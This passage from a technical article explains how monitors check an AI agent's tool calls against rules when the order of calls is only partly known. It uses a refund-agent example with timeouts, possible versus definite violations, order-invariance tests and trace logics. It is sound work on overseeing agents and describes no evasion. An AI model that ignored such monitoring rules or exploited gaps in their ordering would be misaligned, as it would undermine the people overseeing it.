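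A tool that returns "accepted" and pays later doesn't fit the model, because the payment falls outside the interval. We can instead treat the call as adding a job to a queue, which happens before the tool responds, and the payment as a separate operation that the harness can't observe. We also need to split a call with two effects at different times into two operations.

### Timeouts as pending calls

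Herlihy and Wing call an invocation pending if it has no response. Their definition allows the sequential history S either to include a pending operation with a suitable response, since it may already have taken effect, or to leave it out, since it may not have.

A call that times out should be treated as still pending. In the refund run, the error message at 5 s comes from the harness, not from the payment service, so the first refund call is still pending at 5 s, 7 s and 89 s. In real-time order, a call precedes only calls that begin after its response, so a pending call precedes none. The harness therefore cannot rule out that the first refund took effect before the verification, between later calls, after all of them or not at all.

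The 1990 definition of linearizability does not require a pending call to come after calls that finished before it began. *Linearizability: A Typo* (Sela, Herlihy and Petrank, 2021) points out that <_H covers only calls with a response in H, so a pending call could go anywhere in S. In the paper's example, a variable starts at 0 and one process reads 1 before any process has tried to write it. Another process then starts writing 1 but never gets a response. Under the original wording this history is linearizable, because the write may come before the read in S. The paper also shows that linearizability as originally worded is not local.

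The correction changes one symbol in the formula so that the order comes from the history with the missing responses added. A pending call that takes effect must then come after every call that had returned before it began.

The corrected wording makes no difference to the first refund, which began at the same time as the verification. But if the second refund, issued at 6 s, had timed out instead, the original wording would allow a serialization in which it paid out before the verification, which had returned at 2 s. The corrected wording would rule out that serialization.

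### Independent calls

Two calls are independent, or commute, if the final state and the result of each call are the same whichever call runs first. Independence depends on what the calls do, whereas causal and real-time order depend on what happened in a particular run.

Concurrent calls are not always independent. If an agent writes "approved" and "rejected" to the same file in one turn, the writes overlap in time and neither causally precedes the other, but the file's final content depends on which came last.

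Causally ordered calls may also commute. In the refund run, `verify` reads the customer's identity and `notify` sends a message. Swapping them would change neither the state nor the results of the calls. But the agent called `notify` after seeing the result of `verify`, so in this run `notify` could not have come first.

In *Introduction to Trace Theory*, Mazurkiewicz starts from an alphabet of actions and a symmetric independence relation on them, in which no action is independent of itself. Two sequences are equivalent if repeatedly swapping adjacent independent actions can turn one into the other. A Mazurkiewicz trace is a class of equivalent sequences, whereas the trace a monitor reads is a single sequence.

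For example, suppose that among the letters a, b and c, only b and c are independent. The sequence abbca belongs to the trace {abbca, abcba, acbba}. The c can move past one or both b's, but the a's stay at the ends because a is dependent on both b and c.

Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, uses an equivalent definition, in which a Mazurkiewicz trace is a partial order of events labelled with letters. Its members are then the serializations of that partial order. For finite runs, the order has to meet two conditions:

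- If one event comes immediately before another in the order, their letters are dependent.
- Any two events with dependent letters are ordered.

The causal order of the refund run meets neither condition. The verification comes immediately before the notification, although the two are independent. The two refunds are dependent because they have the same letter, but they are unordered.

Methods built on Mazurkiewicz traces rely on the assumption, which Leucker states explicitly, that if a and b are independent and we observe a followed by b, then b followed by a was also possible. This is reasonable for two threads that don't affect each other, but it fails for an agent that chooses b after reading the result of a, because with a different result, or none yet, the agent might have done something else.

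One possible fix is to give the issue, effect and delivery of each call separate letters, and to treat the model's context as a shared resource that deliveries write to and issues read from. A delivery and a later issue are then dependent, so they can't be swapped. The drawback is that whoever writes a rule about calls must specify which of these letters it refers to.

### Read and write sets

A harness can't find out whether two calls commute by trying both orders on a live payment service. It can use declarations instead. Suppose the developer lists what each call c may read, R(c), and what it may write, W(c). Calls c and d are independent if

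W(c) ∩ (R(d) ∪ W(d)) = ∅ and W(d) ∩ R(c) = ∅.

Neither call can then change anything the other reads, so each does the same thing and returns the same result in either order. They also never write to the same place, so neither can overwrite what the other wrote.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Two calls that add 5 and 10 to an account balance both write the balance, but the final balance is the same in either order. The calls are fully independent if each returns only "done", but not if each returns the new balance, because the returned values then depend on the order.

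AsyncFC uses such declarations to decide which calls may run at the same time. Its resources are paths in a tree, like folders, and a label covers either one resource or everything beneath it. A path can contain the call's arguments, so refunds on two different orders touch different paths. AsyncFC treats a function without labels as reading and writing the root of the tree, so a call to it depends on every other call.

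This default is cautious because a declaration that is too narrow can make dependent calls look independent, while one that is too wide only makes the harness run some calls one after another without need. Suppose the developer declares that `refund` writes the order's payment record and `notify` writes the customer's message list, but the refund also updates the customer's store credit, which the notification quotes. Nothing in the declarations connects the two calls, so the customer may read an outdated balance. A checker that uses the same declarations to skip equivalent orders would skip the order that produces the wrong message.

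Shared limits, which are easy to overlook, can also make two calls dependent even when both only read data. If the account has one search left this hour, whichever of two searches runs first succeeds and the other fails.

Feng and colleagues tested whether a language model can write the declarations. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label the functions of a tool-use benchmark, then compared the resulting conflicts with those from human labels on 1,812 pairs of functions. The model's labels missed a dependency in 3.8% of the pairs, or about 69. Most pairs have no dependency, so these misses were about a fifth of the real dependencies (recall was 0.791). The labels also added false dependencies in another 3.8% of pairs.

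With these labels, GPT-4o solved 68.0% of 150 tasks, the same share as with ordinary parallel calling. This is weak evidence that the missed dependencies are harmless. A missed dependency does damage only if the model calls both functions close together and their effects happen in the wrong order, which may be rare in 150 tasks. A developer working with payments would want to check the labels by hand.

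### How many serializations there are

If k calls are unordered and each counts as one event, they have k! serializations. If each call instead counts as two events, an issue and a return, the 2k events would have (2k)! orders without constraints. Each call's issue must precede its return, which halves the number once per call and leaves (2k)!/2ᵏ serializations.

| Calls | One event per call | Issue and return |
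|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 90 |
| 5 | 120 | 113,400 |

The last column includes orders in which one call returns before the harness sends another. If the harness sends all the calls before any of them returns, two calls have only four possible orders, and five have 5! × 5! = 14,400.

Grouping calls into turns reduces the number of possible serializations. If every call gets an answer and the harness waits for all of a turn's results before starting the next turn, the effects of one turn all precede those of the next. The total number of serializations is then the product of the number for each turn. For example, turns with two, three and two calls give 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 serializations of the effects.

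A single unanswered call can add many possible orders, because later turns don't limit when it takes effect. Suppose an agent makes one call that times out and then 20 calls one after another, each answered before the next. The timed-out call can take effect before, between or after the other 20, so there are 21 possible serializations instead of the one there would be without the timeout.

### The partial order of the refund run

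The refund run has four effects. Using only the causal constraints that the harness can derive from its record, we get this order:

```
verify ──┬──> second refund
         └──> notify

first refund   (unordered with all three)
```

The verification precedes the second refund and the notification because the harness delivered the "ok" before it issued those calls. The second refund and the notification come from the same turn, so they are unordered. The first refund never returned, so its effect is unordered relative to the other calls. Real-time order gives the same result here if the timed-out call is treated as pending.

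Write v for the verification, r₁ and r₂ for the first and second refunds, and n for the notification. Without r₁ there are two serializations, v r₂ n and v n r₂. The first refund fits into any of four places in each, which makes eight:

| Place of the first refund | Second refund before notification | Notification before second refund |
|---|---|---|
| first | r₁ v r₂ n | r₁ v n r₂ |
| second | v r₁ r₂ n | v r₁ n r₂ |
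| third | v r₂ r₁ n | v n r₁ r₂ |
| fourth | v r₂ n r₁ | v n r₂ r₁ |

The first refund takes effect in all eight of these serializations. At 7 s it is still uncertain whether that refund will take effect, so the harness also has to account for the two serializations without it.

More information removes some of the eight. If someone later learns that the first payment happened at 90 s, only the last row remains. If the payment service's ledger shows only that r₂ came before r₁, three remain: v r₂ r₁ n, v r₂ n r₁ and v n r₂ r₁.

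Misreading the timeout also wrongly removes some possible orders. If a monitor treats the error at 5 s as the return of the first refund, that refund seems to have finished before the harness issued anything at 6 s. Only the first two rows are left, and neither contains the actual order.

If a monitor's atoms don't distinguish the two refunds, the eight serializations reduce to five traces, with r standing for either refund: r v r n, r v n r, v r r n, v r n r and v n r r. The corresponding Mazurkiewicz trace is larger. If the payment service pays each request it gets, `verify`, `refund` and `notify` are all independent, so the class contains all 12 arrangements of v, r, r and n. In one of them, n r r v, the customer is notified before either refund and the identity check comes last. All 12 lead to the same final state, but seven could not have occurred in this run, and a rule about order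 may give different verdicts even on the other five.

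## When the verdict depends on the serialization

A rule is order-invariant on a run if it has the same verdict on every serialization of the run, so the missing order doesn't matter. If the verdicts can differ, a monitor can report definite violations, where every serialization violates the rule, and possible violations, where at least one does.

These are the verdicts on the eight serializations of the refund run's effects, with v for the verification, r₁ and r₂ for the refunds and n for the notification:

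| Serialization | Verification rule | Notification rule | Single-refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ v r₂ n | violated | satisfied | violated |
| r₁ v n r₂ | violated | violated | violated |
| v r₁ r₂ n | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| v r₁ n r₂ | satisfied | violated | violated |
| v r₂ r₁ n | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| v n r₁ r₂ | satisfied | violated | violated |
| v r₂ n r₁ | satisfied | violated | violated |
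| v n r₂ r₁ | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Violations | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The run breaks the verification rule only if a refund comes before the verification. The notification rule holds only when the notification comes last, because any later refund would need its own notification. The single-refund rule fails in every order because the company pays twice. The run therefore definitely violates the single-refund rule and possibly violates the other two.

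Further calls can settle an "undecided" verdict on an unfinished run, but only more information about the order can settle a violation that is possible but not definite. If the first payment turns out to have happened at 90 s, only the last two rows remain, so the run satisfies the verification rule and definitely violates the notification rule. At 7 s, the harness also has to count the two serializations in which the first refund never takes effect. Both satisfy the single-refund rule, so the double payment is only a possible violation until the harness has confirmation that the first payment went through.

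If the partial order lacks a real link, such as a message between two tools, the monitor may report possible violations that could not have happened, but its definite violations are still correct. Adding a false link is worse because it can exclude the actual order. Suppose the monitor treats the timeout at 5 s as the first refund's return, and also has a record that the second refund came before the notification. The only orders left are r₁ v r₂ n and v r₁ r₂ n. Both satisfy the notification rule, but the actual order, v r₂ n r₁, violates it.

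### "Possibly" and "definitely" for global states

*Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) introduced "possibly" and "definitely" for debugging distributed programs. Its predicates describe a global state, which is the state of all processes at one moment, rather than a sequence of events. "Possibly Φ" means some execution consistent with the observations passes through a state where Φ is true. "Definitely Φ" means every such execution does.

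For the verification rule, let Φ be "a refund has gone out and no identity check has taken place". A serialization violates the rule exactly when it passes through a state where Φ is true, so a possible violation is "possibly Φ" and a definite violation is "definitely Φ".

Some rules can't be expressed as predicates on single states, at least if the state records only which calls have happened. Suppose a refund r, a notification n and another call v are unordered, and the rule is that a notification must come immediately after a refund. The sequences v r n and r n v satisfy this rule, and r v n violates it. But every state in r v n also occurs in a compliant sequence. The state after r alone occurs in r n v, and the state after r and v occurs in v r n. No predicate on single states can therefore separate the violation from the compliant runs. Cooper and Marzullo accept this limit, noting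 that temporal predicates are more powerful but also more complex to use.

Whether to raise an alarm on possible or only on definite violations depends on what the alarm is for. Cooper and Marzullo argue that if Φ describes an erroneous state, "possibly Φ" almost certainly indicates a bug, even if the state never occurred in that run. In the refund run, for example, the first payment came long after the identity check, but nothing in the harness ensured this, and with a faster payment service the same two requests could pay an unverified customer. A developer testing the agent would want to know about that, but an auditor deciding whether the company broke its policy on this order needs a definite violation.

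*Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (Weil-Kennedy, Rammal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reports only definite violations. It takes one log per machine, with no shared clock, and reports an error if and only if no interleaving of the logs fits the specification. This can catch errors that don't show up in any single log. In one example, a client's log fits only the branch of a protocol in which the client subscribes to a topic, while the server's log fits only the branch without a subscription, so no interleaving of the two fits the protocol. Leucker describes earlier monitors that take the opposite approach and report a match as soon as any interleaving contains one.

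### "Happened before" and "was known before"

The table of verdicts gives each call one position, at the moment of its effect. That suits a company that wants to keep money from unverified customers. If the company instead wants the agent to wait for the identity check, the rule should compare other moments:

`(¬refund_issued) W verify_returned`

In the refund run, the harness issued the first refund at 0 s and received the "ok" at 2 s. Both times come from the harness's clock, so their order is certain. The run violates this rule regardless of the order in which the effects occurred.

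| Reading of the verification rule | Moments it compares | Verdict on the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| The check happened before the payment | effect and effect | violated in 2 of 8 serializations |
| The check had returned before the harness sent the refund | return and issue | violated |
| The model had the result before the harness sent the refund | delivery and issue | violated |

Some apparent order-dependence comes from giving a call only one position in the serialization. The single atom `refund` covers both the request and the payment, but only the payment's time is uncertain.

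The last two readings differ if the harness runs the calls in a turn sequentially. If the verification then returned "no match", the harness would still send the refund because the model had already requested it. The formula above would still hold because the verification had returned an answer. To require that the check succeeded, an engineer needs an atom that is true only for a positive answer.

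For tools that answer only after they have acted, "was known before" is the stronger requirement, because it implies "happened before". The harness can also check it from its own record. It is therefore usually the better rule when either would serve the company's purpose. However, it makes the agent wait and forbids some harmless runs. For example, if the payment service itself refuses unverified customers, issuing the verification and payment calls in one turn does no damage.

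The notification rule has a similar variant. If the message tells the customer that the money has been paid, the company may want to forbid notifications until a refund has returned, written `(¬notify_issued) W refund_returned`. The refund run definitely violates this too, because the harness sent the notification at 6 s and the payment service first answered at 7 s.

### A test for order-invariance

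Checking the serializations of one run shows whether a rule's verdict depends on the order of events in that run. An engineer would also like to know in advance which rules can depend on order in some run. Peled, Wilke and Wolper (1997) solved this problem for the verification of concurrent programs in *An Algorithmic Approach for Checking Closure Properties of Temporal Logic Specifications*.

Their method treats a rule as a finite automaton, a machine that reads a trace one letter at a time, moves between finitely many states, and accepts or rejects the trace depending on the state it ends in. Every LTLf formula has such an automaton. Peled and colleagues prove that testing single swaps of neighbouring letters is enough. If the rule accepts one sequence and rejects another that differs only by a series of such swaps, the verdict must change at some swap in the series. The sequences immediately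 before and after that swap therefore have different verdicts.

The test is simplest on the rule's minimal automaton, which has no two states that accept exactly the same continuations. Write δ(q, ab) for the state the automaton reaches from state q after reading a and then b. The letters a and b can be swapped anywhere without changing the verdict exactly when, for every state q that the automaton can reach,

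δ(q, ab) = δ(q, ba).

If the two states differed, some continuation would lead to acceptance from one and rejection from the other.

Peled and colleagues apply their test to pairs of independent letters. For an agent, it should cover every pair of calls that a run may leave unordered, whether or not the calls commute. Swapping unordered neighbours can turn any serialization of a run into any other, so a rule that passes for all these pairs is order-invariant on every run. (Two calls with the same letter, such as the two refunds, need no test, because swapping them leaves the trace unchanged.)

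The verification rule's automaton has three states: "waiting", "satisfied" and "violated". From "waiting", a verification moves it to "satisfied" and a refund moves it to "violated", and it stays in whichever of those two states it reaches. The rule therefore fails the test for this pair, because verifying first ends in "satisfied" and refunding first ends in "violated". A notification never changes the state, so the rule passes the test for any pair that includes one.

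The notification rule needs only two states. Any refund leads to "owing" and any notification leads to "settled". A refund followed by a notification ends in "settled", while the reverse order ends in "owing", so the rule fails for this pair.

The single-refund rule has three states, for no refunds, one refund and more than one. Only a refund changes the state, so swapping two adjacent calls leads to the same state. The rule therefore passes for every pair, even though its formula contains a next operator. This means you can't tell whether a rule depends on order just from the operators in its formula.

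Here are the results for these rules and some other common kinds:

| Kind of rule | Example | Pairs for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| existence | `F close_ticket` | none |
| absence | `G ¬delete_account` | none |
| count | at most one refund | none |
| joint occurrence | `F refund → F notify` | none |
| precedence | `(¬refund) W verify` | verify and refund |
| response | `G(refund → F notify)` | refund and notify |
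| next | `G(refund → X notify)` | every pair that includes refund or notify |

The "next" rule is the most fragile because its verdict can change when a call it mentions swaps places with one it doesn't. For example, if the next call after a refund must be notify, a run that calls notify and then verify satisfies the rule, but swapping those two calls breaks it. If a run may leave any two calls unordered, the rules that pass the test are exactly those whose verdict depends only on how many times each call occurs.

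Joint occurrence can replace response and does not depend on order, but it is weaker because it accepts a run in which the customer receives the notification before the refund.

When a rule fails the test, Peled and colleagues' algorithm also returns a pair of letters whose swap changes the verdict. They suggest declaring that pair dependent, so that a verifier no longer treats its two orders as equivalent, and repeating the test until the rule passes. The same pairs show which calls a harness shouldn't run at the same time. The refund run's three rules produce only two such pairs, `verify` with `refund` and `refund` with `notify`, so the harness could still run `verify` and `notify` together without affecting any verdict.

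The test takes time quadratic in the automaton's size when the rule is given as a deterministic automaton. For rules given as temporal formulas, Peled and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. To prove hardness, they take any formula φ and build the rule "the trace starts with a, then b, and φ holds from there on", where a and b may be swapped. If some trace satisfies φ, the new rule accepts a trace that it would reject after the swap, so it isn't order-invariant. If no trace satisfies φ, the new rule rejects every trace, so it is order-invariant. Their theorem concerns infinite traces, but the construction also works on finite ones.

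The work this takes depends on the length of the rule, not the run, and an engineer has to do it only once per rule. They can test rules with two or three states, like those above, by hand.

Rules about the state of the world need an extra step, because the test swaps calls but the rule's atoms describe a state, such as "the account is locked". Peled and colleagues list every way each action may change the atoms and test the rule against every combination. Some combinations may never occur in practice, so a rule can fail this version of the test and still be order-invariant on all real runs.

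Basin, Harvan, Klaedtke and Zălinescu call a formula "interleaving-sufficient" if a monitor can check it on a single interleaving of logs from several machines.

### Whether rules should depend on order at all

Some researchers regard order-dependence as a flaw in the rule. Leucker argues that specifications for concurrent systems should be interleaving-independent. Deutsch, Li and Vianu (2016), in *Verification of Hierarchical Artifact Systems*, call invariance under interleaving a natural soundness condition. Their logic for business workflows can express only properties that don't depend on how independent tasks interleave. This restriction helps with verification, because an algorithm can decide whether all runs of a workflow in their model satisfy a given formula of the logic. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every workflow in the model and every LTL formula.

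The argument is less convincing for agents, because the order of two calls often matters even when they are independent. `verify` and `refund` are independent by their read and write sets, and the final state is the same in either order. But the company has good reason to require `verify` first, because an identity check is useless once the money has gone. Making the verification rule order-invariant would remove its purpose. Declaring the two calls dependent, as Peled and colleagues suggest, is closer to what the company means, but the declaration alone doesn't order the effects in a run. The harness also has to wait for `verify` to finish before it sends `refund`.

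### The cost of checking every serialization

If a rule fails the test, the monitor has to consider the different serializations of each run, but it doesn't need to list them. Cooper and Marzullo's algorithms work with global states, and a run usually has far fewer global states than serializations.

For an agent's calls, a global state corresponds to a consistent cut, a set of events that includes all the predecessors of its members. The cuts form a lattice with the empty set at the bottom and the whole run at the top. Each serialization is a path from bottom to top that adds one event at a time.

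To check a temporal rule, the monitor goes through the cuts in order of size and stores, for each cut, every automaton state that a path to that cut can produce. In the refund run with the notification rule, the cut {v, r₂} has only the state "owing", and {v, n} has only "settled". Both cuts lead to {v, r₂, n}, which has both states because the refund and the notification may have come in either order. At the largest cut, the monitor reports a possible violation if any stored state is rejecting, and a definite violation if all are. In this run, one state is accepting and one is rejecting, so the violation is possible but not definite.

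The refund run has ten cuts and eight serializations, so the method saves no work there. It saves a lot on longer runs. Suppose an agent makes 50 turns of four calls each, and the harness waits for every answer before starting the next turn. The effects have 24⁵⁰ serializations, or about 10⁶⁹, but only 751 cuts. Each call that never gets an answer at most doubles the number of cuts, so three timeouts would raise it to at most about 6,000.

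The number of cuts becomes a problem when many sequences of events run in parallel. For n processes with up to k events each, Cooper and Marzullo put the number of global states at roughly kⁿ. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues give a similar bound for their monitor. If the logs have lengths m₁, …, mₙ and the specification's automaton has s states, the monitor builds at most (m₁ + 1) × … × (mₙ + 1) × s combined states. For three logs of 100 events each and a three-state automaton, the bound is about 3.1 million combined states, which is manageable, while the logs have more than 10¹⁴⁰ interleavings. For a fixed number of logs, the bound is polynomial in their length, but it grows exponentially with the number of logs.

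A monitor can check some rules quickly, however many calls are unordered. *Topological Sorting with Regular Constraints* (Amarilli and Paperman, 2017) studies how hard it is to decide whether a partial order has a serialization in a given set of sequences. It shows that this takes polynomial time for patterns that require certain letters in a certain order and specify which letters may appear in between. The sequences that violate the verification rule form such a pattern: any number of notifications, then a refund, then anything. For each of the three refund rules, the violating sequences and the compliant sequences are both unions of such patterns, so a monitor can find possible and definite violations in polynomial time.

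Other rules are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known for them, and most computer scientists expect none exists. Amarilli and Paperman prove this for the rule that, in a sequence of a's and b's, a b immediately follows every a. With refunds as a and notifications as b, this is `G(refund → X notify)`, the form of rule that ContrAgent supports for calls that must come right after a trigger. They first show that the problem is NP-hard for sequences that strictly alternate (a b a b and so on). If a run contains equally many a's and b's, a b can immediately follow every a only if the two alternate, so a fast method for the "next" rule would also solve the alternation problem.

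For this rule, only definite violations are hard to check for, because a monitor can rule them out only by finding a compliant serialization. An auditor who needs certainty has to solve this harder problem. Possible violations are easy to find, which helps a developer who wants warnings about them. The monitor checks whether any refund could come last or be immediately followed by a call other than a notification.

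NP-hardness is unlikely to matter for a single agent. The proof relies on partial orders in which the number of parallel sequences can grow without limit, and the lattice method runs in polynomial time when that number is fixed. Hardness could matter for a large group of agents whose logs have few links between them, or for a run with dozens of unanswered calls.

### Events that reach the monitor late

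So far, the monitor has had a complete record of events, with only some of their order missing. A live monitor may also receive events out of order, for example when the payment service uploads its log a minute after the messaging service does.

The simplest solution is to buffer events and sort them by timestamp before checking them. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, object that this can delay reporting a violation that is already certain from some of the buffered events. Their monitor processes each event as it arrives and uses three truth values: true, false and unknown. It records periods it has no information about as gaps, and splits a gap when an event arrives that belongs there. Filling a gap can change an unknown verdict to true or false, but it never reverses a true or false verdict. The prototype handled hundreds to thousands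 of events per second, depending on the rule.

Suppose that in the refund run, the tools send the monitor a timestamped message for each effect. Once the monitor has received messages about two refunds, it can report a violation of the single-refund rule, whatever other messages are missing. The verification rule takes longer to check. When a message reports that the check happened at 1.8 s, a refund from before 1.8 s may still be unreported, so the verdict stays "unknown" until the monitor receives a message about such a refund or can rule one out.

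This method can handle late information about the order of events, but not missing information. Basin and colleagues assume that the timestamps put all events in a total order, and they warn that the monitor's conclusions may hold only for those timestamps, since clocks have limited accuracy. If two services' clocks disagree by more than the time between a refund and a notification, the monitor can return a wrong final verdict.

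*Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Henry, Jéron and colleagues, 2024) accounts for clock error in the verdict. It assumes that every clock is within some bound ε of a reference clock, so an event stamped t happened between t − ε and t + ε. Two events on different machines may have happened in either order if their timestamps are at most 2ε apart. For example, if the timestamps are 6.40 s and 6.55 s, the order is uncertain with ε = 0.1 s but known with ε = 0.05 s.

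Their monitor tracks every state that the rule's automaton could be in, given these possible reorderings. It computes verdicts only up to the latest time for which it has every machine's full history, so it is less prompt than Basin and colleagues' monitor. It also needs each machine's messages to arrive in order and without loss. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* applies "possibly" and "definitely" to global states ordered by real-time clocks, and finds that under reasonable assumptions this is more efficient than using Lamport's happened-before relation.

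### Using the gateway's order

Many companies send all tool calls through one gateway, which logs them in a single sequence. An engineer might reasonably argue that the monitor should treat this sequence as the order of the run and ignore other serializations. The log has one clock, and checking it gives one verdict that anyone can reproduce, without any new theory.

For rules about requests, the engineer is right. "The agent never asks to delete an account" and "the agent asks for at most one refund" don't depend on order, and every request passes through the gateway. Rules such as `(¬refund_issued) W verify_returned` do depend on order, but only the order of events at the gateway. The log is enough to check these too, provided it records each call's issue and return as separate events. A log with only one line per call lacks the information this rule needs.

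The log is less reliable for rules about effects. Suppose the gateway sends the calls of a turn in the order the model listed them and logs each one as it is sent. The log of the refund run is then verify, refund, refund, notify, which satisfies the notification rule. But the first payment happened at 90 s, with no notification after it. If the model had listed the notification before the second refund, the verdict would change to a violation, even if the effects had happened in the same order.

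If the gateway sends one call at a time, its log is closer to the order in which the calls take effect, but it still misplaces late effects and omits calls that reach the tools by another route. If the gateway sends calls in parallel, the monitor can still take the real-time order from the log and leave the order of the other pairs of calls undecided.

| What the rule requires | When the gateway's log settles it |
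|---|---|
| no request of some kind, or at most k of them | always |
| one call returned before the gateway sent another | if the log records issues and returns separately |
| the model had a result before it made a request | only if the log also records deliveries |
| at most one payment | if every refund request got a definite answer |
| one effect came before another | if the first call returned before the gateway sent the second |
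| one effect came immediately after another | if, in addition, no other call could have taken effect in between |

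## Logics that are evaluated on the partial order

A monitor that checks the serializations can report that some or all of them break a rule, but the rule still describes a single sequence. Some temporal logics instead evaluate formulas on the partial order, so a formula has one truth value for the whole run and nobody has to choose a serialization.

Most of these logics were designed for Mazurkiewicz traces, where the order comes from a declared independence relation. Bollig designed Causal Past Logic for workflows of several language-model agents, where the order comes from the messages the agents send each other.

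### Formulas about stages of a run

Thiagarajan and Walukiewicz, in *An Expressively Complete Linear Time Temporal Logic for Mazurkiewicz Traces*, define a logic called LTrL. Its formulas hold or fail at a configuration, which is another name for a consistent cut. The empty configuration is the start of the run. The two main operators are:

- ⟨a⟩φ holds at configuration c if an event labelled a can come next and φ holds once it has been added.
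- φ U ψ holds at c if ψ holds at some configuration c′ that contains c, and φ holds at every configuration from c up to but not including c′.

The formula φ has to hold along every path from c to c′. A sequence has only one such path, but a partial order may have many.

Leucker gives the example ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩ψ. On sequences, this formula requires a, then b, then ψ. If a and b are independent, it means the same as ⟨b⟩⟨a⟩ψ, because both formulas require only that ψ hold at the configuration with one a and one b.

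The logic can still express order. Take a run with one verification and one refund, and compare two formulas:

- `G ¬(⟨refund⟩true ∧ F ⟨verify⟩true)`: the refund can never come next while the verification is still to come.
- `F (⟨verify⟩true ∧ F ⟨refund⟩true)`: at some stage the verification can come next, with the refund still to come.

The `G` and `F` formulas give the same result on a sequence. If the `verify` and `refund` calls are unordered, the `G` formula is false, since the refund could come next at the start, but the `F` formula is true. The `G` formula therefore requires the right order in every serialization, while the `F` formula requires it in at least one. The rule's author has to choose between them, whereas `(¬refund) W verify` leaves that choice to the monitor.

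Thiagarajan and Walukiewicz's main result is that LTrL is expressively complete, which means it can express everything that first-order logic can express about traces. First-order formulas quantify over events and state their labels and order, as in "for every refund there is a verification that precedes it". LTL has the same property on sequences, so LTrL captures exactly the LTL rules that give equivalent sequences the same verdict. An engineer who uses LTrL therefore can't write a rule that depends on the order of independent calls, but can still express any LTL rule that doesn't.

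Walukiewicz proved that deciding whether an LTrL formula is satisfiable takes non-elementary time, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height in the formula's length bounds the running time. This is because formulas can use two independent sequences of events to describe and compare enormous counters. Thiagarajan and Walukiewicz themselves thought people were unlikely to be able to use LTrL as a specification language.

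They also found that satisfiability becomes undecidable if an atom describing the state of the world, such as "the account is locked", may change its value arbitrarily from one configuration to another. Satisfiability stays decidable if each atom belongs to one process and only that process's events can change its value.

### A trace logic as a monitor

Leucker builds a monitor for this logic from two automata. One accepts every serialization of every trace that satisfies the formula, and the other does the same for the formula's negation. As it reads the log, the monitor tracks the states each automaton could be in. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the log can bring the formula's automaton to acceptance, "satisfied" if none can bring the negation's automaton to acceptance, and "undecided" otherwise. The monitor reads an ordinary log, and Leucker proves that equivalent logs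 get the same verdict.

Leucker minimizes this monitor, so no smaller machine of this kind gives the same verdicts, but its size is still non-elementary in the nesting of untils. In 2025 an implementation was still future work. Leucker also mentions a reviewer's suggestion to write the rule in ordinary LTL instead and test whether it is order-invariant, as Peled and colleagues do. Both methods produce the same minimal machine for the same rule, so the trace logic has no advantage while the monitor runs, though its formulas may be far shorter.

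A bigger problem for agents arises when `verify` and `refund` are independent and each call is a single event. In that case, no formula can distinguish an agent that waited for `verify` to return "ok" before calling `refund` from one that didn't.

### Formulas about single events

A configuration is a snapshot of the whole system that perhaps no participant ever saw. *Local safety and local liveness for distributed systems*, by Diekert and Gastin, uses local logics, in which a formula holds or fails at a single event. Every other event is before that event, after it or unordered with it. A formula with only past operators depends only on the event and those before it, which are also all that the process acting at that event could know about.

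Local logics need much less computation, with satisfiability and model checking in PSPACE, as for LTL on sequences. They needn't be less expressive either, since Gastin and Mukund (2002) described a local logic that is expressively complete and has PSPACE satisfiability. *Asynchronous wreath product and cascade decompositions for concurrent behaviours* (2021) shows that "previous" and "since" operators for each process are enough to match first-order logic. *An expressively complete local past propositional dynamic logic over Mazurkiewicz traces* (2024) uses locality to translate formulas efficiently into automata distributed over the processes.

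Diekert and Gastin define a local safety property as one that processes can enforce by themselves. Before acting, a process checks that the action and its past together form a permitted partial run. Some simple rules don't meet this definition. Suppose one agent can pay refunds and another can give store credit, but a customer may not receive both. If the agents don't communicate, each sees only its own permitted actions, so both can pass their checks while the customer gets a refund and store credit. Diekert and Gastin's example uses two independent actions, a and b. "Only a's" and "only b's" are each local safety properties, but "only a's or only b's" isn't.

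### Causal Past Logic

Causal Past Logic (CPL) is a local logic with only past operators. Bollig added it to ZipperGen, a Python framework in which a programmer writes a workflow as one global program and the framework derives a separate program for each agent. Each branch or loop is owned by one agent, which decides which way to go and can use a CPL formula as the condition. The owner has to decide immediately, so the formula can't refer to the future and its value is always true or false.

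CPL describes a run as a message sequence chart (MSC). An MSC is drawn with a line for each agent, called its lifeline, and arrows for the messages. Formally, it is a finite set of events, each a local action, a send, a receive or a choice. The events on one lifeline are totally ordered. Every receive has exactly one matching send, but a send may have no receive yet because its message is still in transit. Messages can overtake each other. Each event also has a record of its lifeline's variables just after it.

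The causal order is Lamport's happened-before relation on this chart. An event is visible from e if it happened before e or is e itself. At an event e on lifeline A, the expressions of CPL have these meanings:

| Expression | Meaning at e |
|---|---|
| `x` | the value of the variable x at e |
| `@B.x` | the value of x at the latest event of B visible from e |
| `Y φ` ("previous") | A has an event before e, and φ holds at the last such event |
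| `φ S ψ` ("since") | ψ holds at e or at an earlier event of A, and φ holds at every event of A after that one, up to and including e |
| `@B(φ)` | an event of B is visible from e, and φ holds at the latest one |

Formulas can also use "and", "or", "not" and any predicate on variables that the application supplies. Inside `@B(…)`, the operators Y and S follow B's history instead of A's.

If no event of B is visible, `@B(φ)` is false, and so is any atom that uses `@B.x`. This matters for negation, because `¬@Security(status = critical)` is true both when the security agent has found nothing critical and when nothing has arrived from it. A careful guard must therefore also require a favorable report from the security agent.

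### The code-review example

Bollig's main example has a TestRunner that tests a patch, a Security agent that scans it and a Committer that decides whether to merge it. An Orchestrator hands out the patch and sends the Committer a merge proposal. The Committer's guard is:

```
  @TestRunner.candidate = candidate
∧ @Security.candidate = candidate
∧ @TestRunner(status ≠ failed S status = passed)
∧ @Security(status ≠ critical S status = cleared)
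```

The two equations ensure that the reviews cover the version now up for merging, not an earlier one. The other conditions require a pass with no later failure and a clearance with no later critical finding.

Suppose the TestRunner has five events:

1. It receives the patch and resets its status.
2. The required checks pass.
3. It sends the result to the Committer.
4. A further check fails.
5. It sends an update.

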